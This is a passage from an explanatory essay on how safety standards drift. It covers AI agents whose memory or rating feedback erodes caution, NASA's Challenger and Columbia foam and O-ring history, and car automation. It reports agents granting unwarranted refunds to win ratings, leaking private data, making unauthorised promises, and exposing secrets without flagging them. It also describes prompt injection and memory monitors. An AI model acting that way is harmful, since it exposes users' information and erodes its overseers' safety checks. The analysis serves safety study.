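High ratings from users can teach an agent a specific unsafe habit. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This was one simulation with ten test queries,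 so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

A larger test used 40 prepared cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history in which some action had usually gone well, followed by a query for which that action was wrong. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the history, no model behaved unsafely. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage this mistake, so the 60% measures susceptibility, and the rate in everyday use could be far lower.

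Workflow changes can reduce caution even if every component behaves as before. An optimiser improved a coding system's workflow by having it write three answers and select one, and the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the system refused only when all three attempts did, it would refuse 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, but 4.8% is close enough to the observed 5.6% to suggest that selection alone could account for most of the drop.

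Training can also weaken refusals directly. In the same study, models that invented their own coding exercises and trained on them became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.

### Testing the same agent as its memory grows

Comparing an agent before and after it gains experience doesn't show how it changed in between. Watching it at work has a different flaw, because the work itself can become riskier over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email assistant 1,867 messages, in date order, from the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The assistant's safety violations mounted, but so did those of an assistant with no memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse, which made the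 work riskier.

To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested an assistant on the same 40 questions as its memory grew. They built the memory from a stream of office emails, took a snapshot after every 200 interactions, and tested each snapshot in read-only mode so that the test didn't change the memory. The assistant also answered every question without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the assistant had retrieved. The streams came from Enron and two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, and had about 4,000 interactions each.

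The rate of memory-induced violations usually rose as the memory grew, but the rise depended on the design. Among eight designs, the rate rose most steeply in those that searched widely through old material, reaching 30–50% of test questions in the invented offices. It stayed at about 10–20% in a short-term design that retrieved only the latest items. Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse, because a summary can merge facts from separate cases. For example, one assistant's memory turned emails about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range, and the assistant promised a third employee £20,000. Summaries can't be the whole explanation, since the rate also rose steeply in a long-term design that stored only original text.

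Al-Tawaha and colleagues then shuffled the order of the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. The upward trend mostly remained, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The main exception was a design that stores memories in a tree, whose violation rate dropped substantially when the interactions were shuffled individually.

The percentages are much higher than an office should expect, because many of the test questions came from a set that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, and because the automated judge was too strict. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, a human reviewer confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had flagged. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors inflate every snapshot equally and so can't create a trend. Their audit gives some reason to doubt this, because the judge wrongly flagged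 4.5% of safe answers written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If having a memory increases the errors, a larger one might increase them further. The Enron results are more convincing. There the judge agreed with the reviewer on 98.9% of answers written with memory, and the violation rate still rose, though only to between 5% and 15%.

In most of these violations, the assistant leaked private information, used outdated facts or made promises it had no authority to make. In one, it treated an old approval as permission to approve a student's request again. An assistant with a larger memory has more to leak, so the results don't show that the assistants had become less careful.

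### Coding agents and harmless background notes

A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes closer to measuring lost caution. It used two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, on which agents work inside a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. Each of the 20 tests paired a routine task, such as checking that a service was running, with a note the agent had written earlier about how to do it. Following the note without thought would expose a password or similar secret. The experiment varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless developer text around the note, from none to 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

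The researchers planted unique strings as secrets and searched the agent's replies, files and activity logs for them, so no judge was needed. Exposures increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, most with Claude Haiku 4.5 and least with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 exposed secrets in two of 20 tests on OpenClaw (10%) and six of 20 on SecLaw (30%), a small sample for comparing the platforms. None of the agents flagged the unsafe act.

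Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. Attention dilution means that safety instructions have less influence as the text around them grows. Context normalization means that routine mentions of settings and services make handling material close to passwords seem ordinary. Context normalization resembles normalization of deviance in organisations, though here it would happen within the text that a model reads.

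The experiment tested only whether more background text about routine developer work leads to more exposures. The total length and the amount of developer text increased together, so either dilution or normalization could be the explanation. Adding 20,000 tokens of recipes would test dilution with little normalization, and varying the share of developer text at a fixed length would test normalization. The lack of warnings doesn't help to decide between them, because the agents gave none even without background text, which left no room for a decrease.

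### Repetition and biased feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries. The models worked through three rounds of related questions or tasks, and each response went into the memory before the next round. In half of the trials, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe answers that took time or effort.

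| Share of unsafe responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| With biased feedback | 75% | 85% | 88% |

These figures are averages of the paper's detailed results for all nine models and both kinds of work. The paper's text reports 71.6% for the first round with feedback, a larger gap than one would expect before any feedback had arrived.

The rise across rounds partly reflects harder tests, as with the Enron emails. Qwen3-32B's unsafe responses in the practical tasks rose from 78% to 89% without memory, almost exactly as they did with it. Comparing the two rows within the same round avoids this problem. By the third round, biased feedback had added about eight percentage points. The misleading memories had a larger effect in the question-answering tests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first-round questions without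 memory and 67% with it.

### When fewer refusals are an improvement

A fall in refusals isn't always a loss of caution. It clearly was in Shao and colleagues' coding test, because every request was harmful. But on ordinary requests a boundary can be much too strict, as it was for the automated judge in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study. Of the judge's 159 disagreements with the human reviewer, 78 arose because it flagged standard office work, and another 26 because it classed giving people their own records as a leak. A registrar's assistant with the same boundary would refuse to tell students whether they were on course to graduate.

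Developers can correct this by retraining a model, as Kim and Kim did by removing the stock apology from example refusals. They can then test the new version on both harmful and harmless requests before releasing it. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones. Retraining might change those figures to 4% and 99%, while a growing memory might change them to 4% and 54%. Users with harmless requests would notice the same improvement in both cases. Because the tests include harmful requests, the developer can see the difference and withhold a version that fails. An agent whose boundary shifts during use isn't tested this way unless somebody arranges it.

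### Screening what the agent remembers

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate for harmful requests recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, but both were still far from their original levels.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved before it answers. If the monitor predicts a violation, the agent can drop the suspect items, answer without memory or pass the request on for verification. The monitor caught 97.0% of violations (its recall) for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar. The reported F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, were 0.692 and 0.573, implying that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

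Precision would be lower still in everyday use, where violations are less common than in a test built to provoke them. If a fifth of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor raised a false alarm on about 21% of the safe ones. At that rate, in an office where one request in 100 leads to a violation, only about one alarm in 22 would be correct. Some of the alarms counted as correct were probably false too, because the researchers scored the monitor against the same over-strict judge. A false alarm does little harm when it only makes the agent answer without memory, but if that happened on a fifth of requests, the office would lose much of the benefit of memory.

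Screening works best when a particular item is out of place, such as one patient's record in a reply to another patient. It works less well for the coding agents' problem, where each piece of background text was harmless and the risk grew with the total amount.

Agents can also correct their own memories. Xie and colleagues gave them a tool for rewriting misleading entries and, for the question-answering tests, a web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers in the first round fell from 67% to 19%. Even with the tool, biased feedback raised the rate to 30% by the third round, and most models got worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on. With a more elaborate memory system, A-MEM, the tool sometimes increased unsafe responses. Qwen3-32B's rate in the first round of practical tasks rose from 60% to 74%.

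### Separating the writer from the checker

An agent that corrects its own memory relies on the same judgement that may have gone wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting agents write memories but having a separate layer decide which ones to keep. The layer would reject any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts, and would filter what the agent reads by age, origin and access rights. It would also keep an unalterable log of the original events alongside the working memory, so that operators could correct the memory or roll it back.

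The log is meant to stop small distortions from adding up. In Lam and colleagues' example, repeated summarising turns a liking for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food. If each summary adds an error of at most e, the total after T summaries could reach T × e. Checking the memory against the log every N summaries limits the error to about N × e, plus whatever the check fails to correct. For an agent that has made 5,000 summaries, checking every 50 would make the limit about 100 times smaller. The proof assumes that the check reliably restores the memory, which is hard to do.

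A contradiction test would also miss some kinds of loosening. If the protected facts included the warehouse robot's 2.0 m rule, the layer would reject a note saying that 1.5 m is enough, but accept one saying that 200 approaches to 1.5 m had caused no injury, since that is true and doesn't contradict the rule. A few dozen such notes might persuade a language model to ignore the rule. A limit enforced outside the model would still hold. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering can block legitimate changes, such as a customer's new address, and that checking every entry takes time. Their design is a proposal with hypotheses for others to test, so no results yet show how well it works.

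### Testing again after release

A test before release covers only the memory the agent had at the time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of giving fixed questions to read-only snapshots would also work as a routine check on agents in service. At least a core set of the questions would have to stay the same, because otherwise a change in the results might come from the questions rather than the agent. The check should also include harmless requests, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

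A small test can miss a small rise in an agent's violation rate. If the rate has risen from zero to 5%, a 40-question test has an 87% chance of revealing at least one violation. If it has risen to 1%, the chance is only 33%. An agent that passes all 40 questions could still have a violation rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three.

The interval between tests matters too. The customer-service agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds, after a single well-rated refund, so an annual inspection could have left it giving away money for months. It is better to schedule tests by number of interactions than by date. An assistant that handles 200 emails a day would need a new test every day at Al-Tawaha and colleagues' interval of 200 interactions.

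## Normalization of deviance and shifting standards

Regular tests catch a loss of caution only if the standard for passing them stays the same. After almost every space shuttle flight, NASA recovered the booster rockets, took them apart and reviewed the damage before a later launch. Its standard for one part still became looser over four years. On 28 January 1986 that part failed, destroying the shuttle *Challenger* and killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decisions behind the launch, called this process the normalization of deviance. She told Times Higher Education in 1996 that behaviour that outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

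### From no damage to acceptable damage

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed every joint, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. The designers expected no gas to reach the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when gas did reach them, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

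The same cycle repeated for years. Engineers found damage after a flight, reported it as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. A formal review then accepted the risk. After the shuttle flew again and returned, the next review judged new damage against what the last one had accepted. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why this caused so little alarm. Flights with damage were often followed by flights with less or none, so the engineers thought they had the problem under control. They thought an unusually bad result had an unusual cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the joint was working as predicted.

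The table shows the deepest primary ring erosion on each flight that had any, in thousandths of an inch (about 0.025 mm each). Field joints connect the segments, and nozzle joints attach the nozzle. The last column summarises the Presidential Commission's reconstruction of how later launch reviews treated the damage.

| Flight | Launch | Field joints | Nozzle joints | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
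| 2 | November 1981 | 53 | 0 | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 10 | February 1984 | 40 | 39 | "Acceptable" |
| 11 | April 1984 | 0 | 34 | Left out of the top-level review |
| 12 | August 1984 | 28 | 46 | "Allowable" |
| 15 | January 1985 | 38 | 0 | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16 | April 1985 | 0 | 68 | No mention found |
| 17 | April 1985 | 0 | 171 | "Closed" |
| 18 | June 1985 | 0 | 23 | No mention found |
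| 20 | August 1985 | 0 | 64 | "Within experience base" |
| 22 | October 1985 | 0 | 75 | Within "previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | November 1985 | 0 | 39 | No anomalies reported at the top level |
| 24 | January 1986 | 4 | 11 | No anomalies reported at the top level |

Before a field joint failed and destroyed *Challenger*, managers had accepted increasingly serious kinds of joint damage. At first they accepted erosion of the primary ring. Then some soot got past that ring on flight 12, heat reached the secondary ring on flight 15, and the secondary ring itself eroded on flight 17. A graph of erosion depth in the field joints would not have shown this change, because the deepest erosion before the accident occurred on flight 2.

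Damage also became more frequent, partly because of a safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the rings to test whether they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty through which hot gas later reached the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-joint problems rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew of this side effect but wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

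The size of the remaining margin depended on which figures were compared. In March 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 90 thousandths of an inch. A ring with 95 thousandths missing had sealed in the laboratory at three times the motor's pressure, which left a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, later told the Presidential Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. In a later test, a ring had sealed with 125 thousandths missing, and he compared that with the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint, 53 thousandths, rather than with the worst that could happen.

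Flight 17 then had 171 thousandths of an inch of erosion in a nozzle joint, when the latest calculation had put the maximum at 70. Mulloy explained that the calculation assumed the primary ring had sealed, but this one never had. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy and his colleagues had instead blamed the leak check, which was done at a low pressure that could miss a faulty ring, and had raised the test pressure.

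None of the past flights had taken place in conditions like those of the last one. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch, 22 Fahrenheit degrees colder than on any earlier flight. When Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold the night before, managers compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Field joints had shown damage or overheating on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all fall in the damaged group by chance only about once in 300 times. The chance is still only about one in 90 among flights 10 to 24, which all had the high-pressure check on their field joints.

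### A gamble or a mistake

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival encouraged NASA to lower its standards a little further. Vaughan, who had begun her research expecting to find misconduct, disagreed. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's own rules. After working through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake. The people who kept launching believed that their tests and flights had shown the joint to be safe.

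That explanation fits the managers better than some of the engineers. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA, called leaving the joint design unchanged "unacceptable". In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint could cause a fatal accident, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" These men had not come to see the damage as normal, but they could not get their view accepted. The remedy depends on what the managers believe. Punishment may deter those who know they are gambling, but it does little about those who sincerely believe the evidence supports them and who need to see how far their standard has moved.

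### Foam before Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after another long run of accepted damage. Pieces of the fuel tank's insulating foam broke off during launches. On *Columbia*'s flight in January 2003, one struck the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the history of the foam with that of the O-rings and adopted Vaughan's term for both. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so its agreement is not independent confirmation of her theory. The cases are also known because they ended in disaster. NASA did ground the shuttle for other faults, such as damaged wiring, that were clearly linked to losing it.

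The original requirement was that no debris come off the critical part of the tank. On the first flight, in 1981, so much debris hit the shuttle that technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Of the 79 flights with usable pictures, 65 showed foam coming off. At first NASA formally recorded the large foam losses as anomalies, which had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. Over time managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights, and they called problems that resembled earlier ones "in-family".

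In October 2002 a piece of foam of about four litres broke off the left-hand ramp where the tank joined the shuttle. This time managers did not class the loss as an anomaly. They asked for a study of the cause, but its deadline slipped until after two more flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

The argument on a slide in the review before the first of those flights was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from that ramp. By the rule of three, 112 safe flights put a 95% upper bound of about 2.7% per flight on such damage, which is high for an accident that kills everyone aboard. But only three of those flights provided evidence of what a piece from the ramp would do, and three harmless losses leave an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next one is catastrophic. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later identified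 six losses before *Columbia*'s flight, which still leave a bound of 39%.

NASA's safety office also reported a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. Its calculation covered 61 flights, left out earlier losses, and treated the left and right ramps alike, although no one had ever seen the right one lose foam. The Board found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Both figures came from past flights, but the safety office chose a period that made the loss look rare.

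### Ten small cuts to the robot's distance

NASA could move away from its original standard without anyone proposing to abandon it, because reviewers only had to accept something close to what the previous review had accepted. The warehouse robot can lose its margin in the same way if its manager reviews the distance after each period without an accident and may approve a cut of up to 5% from the current figure.

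| Review | New distance | Cut since last review | Cut since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 m | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.81 m | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.71 m | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.55 m | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.20 m | 5% | 40% |

If each review cuts a 2.0 m safety distance by 5%, the distance after ten reviews is 2.0 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.2 m. No single review approves the full 40% cut, and a manager asked to go straight from 2.0 m to 1.2 m would probably refuse.

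A fixed baseline exposes the problem early. With the original braking and walking speeds, the robot needs 1.90 m at full speed. The first cut removes all the slack, and the second leaves the robot nearly 10 cm short. A manager who compared each proposal with this calculation would reject the second cut. Even without the calculation, the last column of the table would show how much of the margin was gone.

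The danger would show up much more slowly in the accident record. Under the earlier extreme-value estimate from 40 lurches, with ξ at zero, the risk of an accident rises from about 1 in 20,000 shifts at 2.0 m to 1 in 93 at 1.2 m. This is roughly a 210-fold increase, though no single review doubles the risk. If the manager holds a review every 30 shifts, there is a 57% chance of reaching the tenth review without an accident. After that, at 1.2 m and three shifts a day, the robot would injure somebody about once a month.

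A moving baseline doesn't always lead to looser margins. If each review were as likely to lengthen the distance by 5% as to shorten it, ten reviews would typically move it by about 16% in one direction or the other. Small changes become a one-way drift under steady pressure, such as the shuttle programme's launch schedules and tight budget, or the warehouse's daily delivery figures.

A fixed baseline can also be changed. If engineers establish the stronger braking figure from the earlier example, the required distance falls to about 1.51 m, which makes the fifth cut acceptable but not the sixth. The engineers have then changed the baseline openly, for a reason others can check, whereas a period without accidents is no reason to believe the brakes are better.

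An unrealistic baseline can fail too. Shuttle flights broke the rule against debris from the start, and a rule that almost every flight breaks gives little warning when things get worse. NASA could have stopped flying until it fixed the foam, or tested how large a piece the wing could survive and made that the new limit. Instead, the rule stayed in the specification while managers used past flights as the working standard. Before the accident, NASA had not tested what would happen if foam from the ramp hit the front edge of a wing.

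### What people learn from near misses

A near miss can support opposite conclusions. On flight 17 the primary ring failed and the secondary ring held. One engineer could conclude that the backup worked, and another that one seal had failed and the other was damaged. Both are right, but only the first conclusion makes the next launch look safer. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan recalls that the worst erosion so far had not caused a failure, so the engineers worked on a fix without much urgency.

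An even closer call came in 1988, when debris from a booster struck the shuttle *Atlantis*, leaving 707 marks and knocking off one tile. Its commander later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that hot gas might have burned through the skin if there had not been a thick aluminium plate at that spot. The plate was there to cover an antenna, so it was luck that it protected the shuttle, and that luck was no reason to accept another strike. During the flight, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. When foam hit *Columbia* 14 years later, managers declined requests for pictures of the damage.

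Even someone who interprets every near miss correctly can underestimate a rare danger, because small samples usually contain too few rare events. Suppose 100 warehouses each run a robot with a 1% chance of an accident per shift. After 50 shifts, about 60 of the warehouses will have had no accidents. If each warehouse may loosen its robot's safety margin based on its own record, those 60 will do so, although their robots are exactly as dangerous as the rest. A learning algorithm that uses only its own robot's log will make the same error, even though no human psychology is involved. Pooling the records would show about 50 accidents in 5,000 shifts, which matches the true rate of 1%.

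Pooling works less well when machines or conditions differ. The shuttle programme had only 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident, and no number of warm launches could have replaced tests in the cold. Thiokol ran one such test in 1985, which gave more information about a cold launch than the shuttle's safe returns did. It squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint opened at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

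### Signatures that did not stop the drift

NASA formally approved its deviations. Its rules required a system like the booster joint to survive the failure of any single part. In December 1982, after tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had flexed under pressure, managers reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. An official at headquarters waived the requirement the following March, less than a week before the next launch. In later reviews, managers still cited the backup ring as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring.

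After flight 17, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be dealt with before each launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. There is no record of a waiver for *Challenger*'s flight because the tracking system listed the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy called an error. Thiokol had suggested closing the problem while its engineers were still working on a solution. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Presidential Commission that he had been asked to do it.

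The people who signed off often saw less than those below them. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing at NASA's Marshall centre included a warning that cold made gas more likely to get past the O-rings. By the final review at headquarters, the analysis was one page long and did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. Senior managers depended on the project teams for information, and each level passed on a shorter version with a firmer conclusion. The programme funded NASA's own safety staff, who had no means of running tests to challenge its engineers.

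The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a consensus review signed by all responsible parties in effect made no one accountable. It also found that before both accidents, managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*'s launch or get pictures of *Columbia*'s wing had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, often without the data they were requesting.

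Sign-off on the robot's tenth cut would have the same weakness if the form showed only a change from 1.26 m to 1.20 m and a month without accidents. The manager could read the form carefully and honestly sign off on a distance 70 cm below the required one. The form would also have to show the original 2.0 m, the calculation and the recorded near misses for the sign-off to check the drift.

### The AI industry and systems without a culture

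The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that companies are growing used to trusting language models as parts of larger systems, even though the models are unreliable. His main concern is agents that act on a model's output without independent checks. An attacker can exploit such an agent by prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Rehberger says companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security, and over time relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time".

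The comparison with NASA is reasonable for the companies, since they have schedules, competitors and managers who can point to past success. But Rehberger argues from examples and doesn't measure how many companies have reduced their checks or by how much. Some may have done so because their models or defences improved. To distinguish them from companies whose standards slipped, one would have to compare each company's present checks and attack tests with those it required when it first released its agent.

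In one respect, an uneventful record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for the space shuttle. Hot gas left marks on the shuttle's booster joints that engineers could measure after a flight, even when the joints held. An agent that would obey a hidden instruction may show no sign of it until it receives one, so its ordinary tasks don't test for this weakness.

An algorithm's safety standard can drift even though the algorithm has no culture, ambition or fear of contradicting a manager. A program that cuts the robot's distance by 5% of its current value after every quiet month will match the table exactly. A score that rewards deliveries can have the same effect as schedule pressure, and a log that omits near misses can keep information from the people in charge, much as NASA's shortened briefings did.

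Some algorithms, such as the conformal controller, avoid part of the problem by continually adjusting a setting, λ, while keeping the target for average loss, ε, fixed. Normalization would require ε to rise, for example if a program reset it each month to the previous month's failure rate. An inspector would need to check both λ and ε. A language-model agent that loses caution through its own notes may have no such number to check.

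Software also lacks a protection that NASA had but used poorly. Several engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, remembered how the booster joint was supposed to work and objected when it didn't work that way. The warehouse program has no equivalent, and after ten updates it may store only the current distance of 1.2 m. However, its developers can store the original 2.0 m where the program can't change it and have a separate check compare every proposed distance with that figure. Repeated reductions won't change the figure used in the check, but someone still has to decide what happens when a proposed distance fails it.

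## Adaptive cruise control and collaborative robots

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's distance from other cars many times a minute, and collaborative robots do the same with their distance from people. Both use formulas that stay the same however long the machine has run without an accident. Companies can still loosen a machine's behaviour by changing its software, as Tesla and Waymo have done in thousands of cars.

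### Time gaps on the road

The time gap that a driver sets on adaptive cruise control is how long the car would take to cover the space in front of it, so

distance = time gap × speed

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a gap of two seconds is 60 m. At 15 m/s it is 30 m.

The international standard for adaptive cruise control is ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018). The shortest gap it lets a driver select is 0.8 seconds, or 24 m at 30 m/s, which is less than half the two seconds that the Highway Code recommends to British drivers. The system must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, or 45 to 66 m at that speed. ISO has sent its members a draft of the fourth edition.

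Whether a gap is long enough depends on how hard each car brakes. If both start at speed v, the following car needs

v × r + v²/(2a) − v²/(2c)

where r is its reaction time, a is its braking and c is the braking of the car in front. Suppose the following car reacts in half a second. At 30 m/s it needs 15 m if both cars brake equally hard. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower manages only 6, it needs about 34 m, so the 0.8-second setting is too short and the 1.5-second setting is enough. If the cruise control brakes gently, at 3.5 m/s², it needs 87 m, more than any of these settings provides. The driver or a separate emergency brake then has to do the rest.

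"Adaptive" here means that the system responds to traffic. The control loop in the standard uses the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's own motion and the driver's inputs, but not how far the car has driven without a crash. If the driver chooses a two-second gap, the car keeps 60 m at 30 m/s, even after 100,000 km without an accident. The manufacturer decides in advance how short the gap may be, and the driver chooses within that limit, although the driver may grow bolder or less attentive once the system is on.

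### When the car does the driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The driver can override the system at any time, but the system must manage every situation, including its own failures. The regulation therefore sets the following distance instead of leaving it to the driver.

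The text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria sets the minimum following distance as the car's current speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. The time gap grows with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which gives a distance of about 27 m at 60 km/h. The original regulation allowed no higher speed, but amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023. For the higher speeds, the group drafting the rules worked on following distances "in line with traffic rules", which differ between countries.

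Other drivers can make it temporarily impossible to keep the minimum distance. If a car pulls in 12 m ahead at 60 km/h, the automated car is about 15 m too close. The regulation requires it to restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. Driving 1 m/s slower than the other car would do this in about 15 seconds. The required distance doesn't change during that time, and it wouldn't change after a thousand harmless cases like this. NASA, by contrast, treated each flight that survived damage as a reason to accept similar damage on the next one.

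### Cruise control that learns a driver's habits

Researchers have also designed cruise controls that learn how closely a particular driver likes to follow. A typical design fits a model to recordings of the driver and uses it to propose an acceleration. A second controller with fixed safety limits checks the proposal before the car acts on it.

The fixed limits are needed because a driver's habits are evidence of what feels comfortable, not of what is safe. Suppose one driver usually follows at 1.2 seconds and another at 0.6. At 30 m/s, a system with a floor of 0.8 seconds would give the first driver the preferred 36 m but keep the second at 24 m instead of the preferred 18 m. The second driver may have followed at 0.6 seconds for ten years without a crash, but in that time the car in front will rarely have braked as hard as it could.

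Learning an average can also remove caution that the driver had. A driver who follows the Highway Code, keeping two seconds in the dry and four in the wet, and who drives in rain a fifth of the time, keeps an average gap of 2.4 seconds. A cruise control that used this average in the rain at 30 m/s would follow at 72 m, whereas the driver would have kept 120 m. The floor wouldn't prevent this, because 2.4 seconds is well above it. The system would have to learn wet and dry roads separately, or have a higher floor for wet ones.

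### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a small group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving package, which drives under the driver's supervision. The update added a "rolling stop", which let the car pass through junctions with a stop sign on every road at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

Tesla later described the function in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Seven conditions had to hold:

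- the driver had switched the function on
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

These conditions would exclude many dangerous crossings, but several depend on what the car detects. A full stop is partly meant to protect a cyclist whom the car or its driver has missed. If the software misses the cyclist, it will register all seven conditions as met. At 5.6 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² travels about 1.8 m before it stops.

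Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars to disable it. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports connected with rolling stops. It wrote in its notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that it had acted "proactively", but the dates suggest that the regulator's questions prompted the decision.

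The rolling-stop function was withdrawn despite fifteen months without a known crash. The filing doesn't give the number of rolling stops, which is needed to apply the rule of three. If the cars had made a million without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about three per million stops. That is low, but the rate for full stops might be lower. Drivers were also supervising, and some may have braked when the car was about to make a mistake, so the record reflects the car and driver together.

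Tesla let each driver decide whether to use rolling stops, much as drivers choose a following gap. But manufacturers and others agreed on the minimum gap set in ISO 15622, while Tesla decided on its own that a car could roll past a stop sign. American traffic law requires a full stop there, whatever the driver's record.

### Waymo's more assertive taxis

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, loosened its cars' behaviour for a different reason, which was that too much caution was getting in the way of the service. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a regular passenger said her taxi was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding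 in San Francisco and said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped lorry, for example, as a human driver would.

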